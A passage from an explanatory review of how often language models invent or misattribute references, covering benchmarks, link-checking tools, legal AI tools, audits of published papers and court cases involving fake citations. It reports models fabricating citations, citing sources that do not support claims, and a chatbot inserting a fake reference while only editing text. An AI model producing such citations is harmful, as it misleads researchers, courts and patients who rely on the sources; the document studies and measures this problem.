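| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

With search, GPT-5.2 and Opus both got about 93% of their references right, so they would score about the same on a test that only involved looking references up. But when GPT-5.2 gave a correct reference, the source failed to support the claim about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for Opus.

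Fan and colleagues think the difference comes from the kinds of sources the models used. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. Many of these are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read online. Its lower rate may therefore be partly due to easier sources, which a researcher might not want in a bibliography. The judge's 1,500-word limit could also widen the gap, because the judge is more likely to miss a supporting passage in a long paper than in a short article.

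Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine also rose over the three turns, which the researchers attribute to models building on their earlier mistakes. Only two models had search in this test. The judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open models had no built-in search.

### Copying the details

In the simpler test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the models only had to find a named paper and write its record in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic entries. The 931 papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and fell into three groups: highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, rarely cited ones from 2015 to 2025, and recent ones from 2025 and 2026. The models used web search for 97.4% of the entries.

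| Share of fields correct | Highly cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |

Overall, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries had no errors, because an entry has up to nine fields. Even that figure overstates accuracy, because the main scoring accepted an author list if the first author's surname was right. Under that rule 90.7% of author lists passed, but only 79.6% had all the right surnames.

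Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from a different paper or the wrong version of the right one. Page numbers had the largest drop in accuracy between highly cited and recent papers, from 93.2% to 41.4%.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The drop in accuracy for recent papers is weak evidence for this, because search engines may not have indexed the newest papers yet. All three models did worse on AI papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, and the researchers attribute that to indexing. The models also got fewer details right for rarely cited papers, which is stronger evidence because most of these papers had been out long enough for search engines to find them. But fewer web pages list the details of little-known papers, which could also explain the lower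 accuracy.

Gemini's accuracy hardly fell between rarely cited and recent papers, so much of the problem may lie in how well a system searches.

The researchers also tried to repair the entries with their tool, clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the published record without using a language model. When the models revised their finished entries against these records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%. The revision introduced an error in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the models used the tool while still searching.

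The size of the gain is uncertain because Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of the answer key. An entry copied from the tool would often match the key even when the underlying record was wrong.

### Invented links and expired ones

Rao and colleagues checked the links that ten systems gave in answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They used the Wayback Machine to tell expired links from invented ones. The number of links per question is calculated from their totals.

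| System | Links per question | Invented | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
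| GPT-4o mini search preview | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invent 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models, so the figures show only that one agent did badly. At each agent's rate, a typical Gemini report contained about 15 invented links and a typical OpenAI report one or two.

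The researchers suggest that Gemini's agent may blend addresses from several pages it has read, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They could not check either idea because the companies do not publish how their agents work.

A dead link with an archived copy can be a sign that a model copied the link from search results, because a search index contains some pages that have since gone offline. The four GPT-4 models in the table gave about 109 dead links, none with an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without relying on search results. A fault in the archive lookup could produce the same pattern, for example if tracking codes at the end of the links stopped the archive from recognizing them.

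A fresher search index would reduce expired links, while restricting a model to citing addresses it has retrieved would prevent invented ones.

The range of 3% to 13% covers only the systems that Rao and colleagues kept. They excluded 13 others from the same dataset, including three whose links all appeared to be invented, which suggested that these three had not searched the web.

A larger test of three newer models found that 8.2% of 168,021 links were dead, and the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The researchers took the links from the search tools' records instead of the text of the answers, so the dead links are more likely to be outdated search results than inventions.

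### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues then gave the three newer models 435 questions and access to their link-checking software, urlhealth, so the models could replace bad links before finishing an answer.

| Links that did not work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but "below 1%" is too low. The study's detailed results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented and another 0.6% as expired. These figures may include links the model proposed and later dropped.

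The checker also could not classify 10% to 20% of each model's links, mostly because websites blocked it. When the researchers opened a separate sample of such links in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applied here, roughly 1.5% to 3% of the final links would not work.

A model also has to act on the checker's warnings. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links still did not work.

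The test did not check whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model can pass a link checker by citing any working page on roughly the right subject, so fixing dead links could turn some invented citations into unsupported ones. Finding out would require running a judge like HalluHard's on the answers before and after the repair.

### Legal research tools

Legal research should suit retrieval well, because the publishers of legal databases already hold the texts. Some of these companies advertised their AI tools as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim with more than 200 legal questions, and registered their plan in advance so they could not adjust it to fit the results. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point.

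By this definition, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI did best: it hallucinated in 17% and was accurate in 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in 33% and was accurate in 42%. GPT-4, which the researchers included for comparison, hallucinated in 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over 17% of queries, about the same as Lexis+ AI. That rate includes the more than 60% of queries that Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer or answered incompletely. Among its complete answers, more than two in five were hallucinated, about the same as for Westlaw.

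The examples show how retrieval can fail even with a good database. Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did set out that test, so looking up the citation or comparing the answer with the opinion's text would not reveal the error.

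Magesh and colleagues explain that similar wording is a poor guide to which legal documents are relevant, because the right rule also depends on the court, the date and any special conditions. Other kinds of research have a related problem. *DRNOISE* (July 2026), a benchmark of deep research agents, found that a single plausible but conflicting document can mislead these agents even when the available records contain the right answer.

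These percentages are not rates of invented cases, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the tools. HalluHard offers a rough update, since Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' study. With search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6% in law. Those rates are shares of individual claims, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers.

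### Did the models actually search?

One large study seems to contradict the evidence that search helps. Xu and colleagues found that the average share of invalid references was 52.65% with search and step-by-step reasoning off, and 54.78% with both on. The rate changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models, including Phi-4, which went from 87.47% to 87.48%.

Such tiny differences suggest that most of the models did not search, or did not use what they found. The prompt asked for references "based on your knowledge" of the field, which gave the models little reason to search. The OpenRouter setting may also have failed to activate the developers' own search tools. The researchers do not report how many searches the models made, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch recorded the searches and found that nearly every request triggered one.

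The rates of a few models did change. ERNIE 4.5's fell by 7.65 points, while GPT-5's rose by 16.42 and UI-TARS 1.5's by 18.72. Xu and colleagues always switched search and reasoning on together, so either could have caused these changes. The UI-TARS result is also based on few references, since the published rates imply that only about 15% of its readable references came from requests with search on. The experiment shows that turning on a search setting may have no effect, but it does not show that searching itself is unhelpful.

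Models with a working search tool also often don't use it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of them, Grok 4.3 on 766, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584 and GPT-5.3 on only 140. The developers' standing instructions explain part of this. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634.

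Searching more often did not guarantee better answers. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, search improved the scores of GPT-5.3, Grok and DeepSeek by between 0.5 and 0.7 points on the prompts where they used it. Claude, which searched most, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. That drop is too small to be very meaningful, because the automated grader's scores were within one point of human graders' scores only 67% to 77% of the time.

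Amani and colleagues also found that some claims in the answers came from pages the model had retrieved but not cited. A reader who follows the citations would not find the support for those claims.

The study did not measure invented references, and no test from the second half of 2026 appears to have done so for models with search. But it indicates how often people get answers without a search. In conversations that users donated to the researchers, ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its replies and Claude in under 3%, although the share has been rising. A request for sources probably triggers a search more often than most prompts do. When it doesn't, the model cites from memory, and the closed-book rates are the better guide to how many references are invented.

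## How do benchmark rates compare with the invented references found in published work?

Invented references are far rarer in published papers than in benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found that about half of the references models wrote for their benchmark were invalid, compared with 0.03% of the references in the conference papers they audited. Two larger audits of preprints and medical journals found rates from about 0.004% to 1.9% of references, depending on the archive and on what they counted.

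### What the three audits counted

Xu and colleagues checked about 2.2 million references in papers from eight leading conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security, held from 2020 to 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references because it found no record with a similar enough title. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for these works and checked each reference at least twice. Of the 739 references they confirmed as invalid, 603 pointed to works that nobody could trace, and 136 gave wrong details for real works. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

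The team also checked 400 references that the software had accepted and found no invalid ones, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a large number of missed fakes. If 0.7% of the accepted references had been invalid, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none in 400, and 0.7% of 2.2 million is more than 15,000.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review, while PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles. The paper measures how much the share of references with untraceable titles has risen since language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

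The study's figure of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data end in August. PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August total, although the researchers sampled only a tenth of the recent papers there. The SSRN figures are hard to reconcile. SSRN papers contributed an average of nearly 400,000 references a month, and 1.91% of that would be about 7,500, but the study estimates only 767 hallucinated references for August. Either few SSRN papers had usable reference data that month or one of the figures is wrong.

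Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published the third audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. It covers nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method:

1. Look up the identifier attached to each reference in PubMed and Crossref, and fetch the record.
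2. Compare the record with the reference, and flag the reference if they differ too much.
3. Filter out likely false alarms, such as shortened titles.
4. Search PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining references. If none of them has the work, label the reference fabricated. If the work exists but the identifier is wrong, label it an error.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In a check of 500 records, 91% of the "fabricated" labels were right.

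| | Xu and colleagues | *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Lancet audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| References checked | 2.2 million | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| Period | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 to August 2025 | 2023 to February 2026 |
| What counts | Untraceable works and wrong details, confirmed by hand | Untraceable titles above the earlier level | Works in no index, cited with an identifier |
| Latest rate | 1.61% of papers | 0.21% to 1.91% of references | 0.36% of papers |

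The Lancet audit's best-known result is a rise in fabricated references from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The rate of papers with at least one fabricated reference was lower in early 2026, at one in 277, or 36 per 10,000. The audit also reports rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. These appear to count affected papers, because the audit's overall rate of 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 is a plausible average of the two, while its overall rate of 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 is not.

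The two larger audits' rates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. At the end of 2025, the Lancet audit was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It could check about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references it checked were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in the other audit.

Much of this difference probably comes from the 23% of references that the Lancet audit left out because they lacked a suitable identifier. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) says a DOI was enough for a reference to be included, while Practical Neurology reports that it needed a PubMed number. Under either rule, invented references are probably more common among those left out. Practical Neurology adds that the audit did not estimate how many fabrications it missed, so its rate is best read as a minimum.

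### Why benchmark rates are so much higher

Leaving aside people's own mistakes, a published reference is invented only if a model wrote it, the model made it up, and nobody removed it:

published rate = m × h × s

Here m is the share of references that models wrote, h is the share of those that are invented, and s is the share of invented references that survive checking. A benchmark measures only h. The table shows how large m would have to be to produce the 0.39% estimated for arXiv. The last column uses a value of h closer to that of models with web search.

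| Invented references that survive checking | m if models invent 50% | m if models invent 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8% | 8% |
| Half | 1.6% | 16% |
| One in ten | 8% | 78% |

The published rate could therefore arise if authors rarely take references from models and check none of them, or if they take most of their references from models and check them carefully.

A survey by Xu and colleagues suggests that m is small. When preparing references, 72.6% of respondents said they use the "cite" button in Google Scholar, 17.9% export them from publishers' websites, and 4.8% copy them from other papers. That leaves less than 5% for all other methods, including AI. Of the 86 people who answered a question about AI, 75 use AI tools in their research, but nearly all of those 75 use them to polish text.

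Chatbots can also add invented references when editing a text. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described using a chatbot to edit a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that such tools invent references and checked them all, but only the journal's editor noticed a fake one that the chatbot had inserted. Benchmarks that prompt for a list of papers do not test for references added during editing.

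Moderators and journals seem to remove relatively few invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% pass arXiv's moderation and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version. If both figures applied to the same papers, about two-thirds of invented references would remain after both stages. The benchmark rate of 50% is more than 100 times the arXiv rate, so most of the gap must arise before submission. Authors either don't take most of their references from models or remove the invented ones themselves.

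### What researchers say they check

A survey by Xu and colleagues offers some evidence on how carefully authors and reviewers check references. They received 97 responses and dropped three for inconsistent answers.

Of the remaining 94 respondents, 41.5% said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them. That habit spreads errors from Google Scholar and other papers, but it doesn't show that authors accept invented references from chatbots. The answers from the 75 AI users are more relevant. Thirteen said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 31 said they encounter hallucinated references "often" or "very often", so those 31 must be catching at least some of them.

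Reviewers appear to catch few invented references. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 23 do not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the answers are consistent with the high rate at which invented references survive from preprint to journal.

Xu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and by emailing 300 authors and program committee members, so people already concerned about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they were, since 86.7% reported verifying references. Xu and colleagues write that participants who used AI inserted invalid references at significantly higher rates, but their anonymous questionnaire could not measure what people put in their papers.

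### Why most flags on published papers are false alarms

Xu and colleagues' software was correct for 98% of the model-written references it rejected, but for only 29% (739 of 2,530) of those it flagged in published papers. Of the rest, 1,301 were real publications and 490 were websites, code repositories and other nonacademic sources.

Nearly all published references are real, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than there are fake references. The software wrongly flagged 1,791 of about 2.2 million valid references, or 0.08%. The table applies that error rate to 100,000 references of each kind, on the assumption that the software catches every invalid one.

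| | Written by models | In published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid references | 50,000 | 34 |
| Valid references | 50,000 | 99,966 |
| False alarms | 41 | 81 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.9% | 29% |

The software's actual error rate on model output was much higher. If 2% of its 166,876 rejections were wrong, it wrongly rejected about 3,300 of roughly 168,000 real references, also about 2%. Most rejections were still right because half of the references were invalid. With the same 2% error rate, the audit of published papers would have produced about 44,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its flags would have been right.

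Even the 29% overstates how well the software performed, because the researchers filtered out errors in reading the PDF files before they counted the flags. Among references from real papers, 0.4% fell at or below the matching threshold. At that rate, the audit would include about 8,800 such references, more than three times the number the researchers reviewed.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, also found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes. Manual checks confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Most were from one 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

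Conferences that screen submissions therefore need people to review the flagged references. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS both used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. Reviewers could start with the papers with the most flags, since *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that these were the most likely to contain a hallucinated reference. But most affected papers in that audit had only a few hallucinated references, so reviewing in this order would leave many of them until last.

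### Telling model errors from human ones

Untraceable references also appeared before ChatGPT. A 2022 USENIX Security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 systems conference. Xu and colleagues searched that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper.

An auditor usually can't tell from a single reference whether a person or a model invented it, so the audits compare periods. Xu and colleagues found invented references in 1.61% of the 14,607 papers from 2025, or about 235 papers. At the average rate for the previous five years, 0.89%, there would have been about 130. The rise accounts for roughly 105 papers, less than half of those affected in 2025 and about 17% of the 604 affected in the whole audit. Quoting the overall 1.07% as the share of papers with AI-invented references would greatly overstate what the audit found.

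*LLM hallucinations in the wild* tests whether hallucinated references are associated with AI-assisted writing, which it estimates from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Fields with more estimated AI use had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more estimated use.

This does not prove that the models caused the errors. Less experienced authors may both use AI more and make more mistakes without it, and on arXiv, the last authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. The timing is better evidence, because the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four archives.

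The Lancet audit begins in 2023, so it has no period before ChatGPT for comparison. Topaz and colleagues say that the rise may also be partly due to paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and to changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes. They suggest that the rate climbed from mid-2024 because biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to reach publication. This delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate in preprints began its steepest rise at about the same time, and preprints do not have to wait for a journal. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that newer AI tools for searching and writing may have caused the later rise.

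Sometimes the authors reveal which tool they used. In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain because readers could not verify its references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the authors had given Microsoft Copilot a set of PubMed numbers to format as references and had not checked the results. Most of the dozen or so references did not appear in public databases. The authors may have had real papers in mind, which would mean that a model can invent references even when nobody asks it to suggest sources.

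### Invented cases in court filings

Invented references also cause trouble in courts. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, most often fake citations. In an early entry, the 2023 US case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

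The database grew from 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 by November 23, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) described a recent decline in quarterly cases. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 by then in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be real, but the latest figures are incomplete. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November, about 175 more than the quarterly figures would imply if cases were spread evenly through the second quarter. So some older cases were probably added late, and the counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way. Lawyers may also be checking their filings more carefully, which would reduce the number of cases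 even if the models had not improved.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so the count misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. The total also includes some entries in which a party misrepresented a real case rather than citing an invented one. Coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

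Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. The pattern is similar in a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, where Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18 as involving lawyers or law firms. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors.

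Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, while Lee still sees a significant problem. The databases cannot settle this or provide a rate to compare with a benchmark, because they do not record how many filings people prepared with AI.

Court cases and papers also differ in who checks the references. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every cited case, whereas a journal's reviewers gain little from looking up every reference. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

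### From a benchmark score to harm

To link a benchmark score to harm, researchers would need to follow references from the model to the reader, recording which model wrote each reference, whether that model could search, whether the author kept the reference, and whether anyone later relied on it.

The three audits examined finished papers, so they could not identify which model wrote a given reference. The court database has a column for the AI tool, but many entries list only "implied" or "unidentified". *LLM hallucinations in the wild* notes that laboratories study hallucination in controlled settings and that much less is known about how common it is in actual use.

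The number of fabricated references is also a poor measure of harm. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, criticized the Lancet audit for not separating references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and favored correcting papers in which these were incidental. At the other extreme, one paper on urinary surgery had 30 references that the audit could check, and 18 of them were fabricated.

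Topaz has also said that the problem directly affects patients, because doctors follow guidelines that rest on published research. This is plausible, especially because review articles were affected more often than other papers, but the audit did not trace any fabricated reference through to a guideline or a treatment. Harm is easier to see in court, where judges have fined lawyers and dismissed a complaint.

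Trends over time cannot replace this evidence. Fabricated references in biomedical papers were still increasing in early 2026, while court cases appear to have fallen later that year. Both trends could be consistent with models improving, since many of the early 2026 papers were written in 2025. The totals also depend on how many people use AI and how carefully they check its output.

Evaluators in other fields have begun to compare benchmarks with actual use. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for questions about Korean finance, compares the errors its makers planted with errors that two models made on their own and with statistics from a working system. The comparison helps show whether a benchmark's errors are realistic, but not whether a model that scores better does less harm.

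A randomized trial could test part of that link for references. Researchers could assign writers to models with different benchmark scores, have them all write a literature review on the same topic, and count the invented references in the final drafts. Experts could then judge whether any conclusions depended on those references. The better model's advantage might be smaller in the final drafts than on the benchmark, because writers who trust a model more may check its references less.
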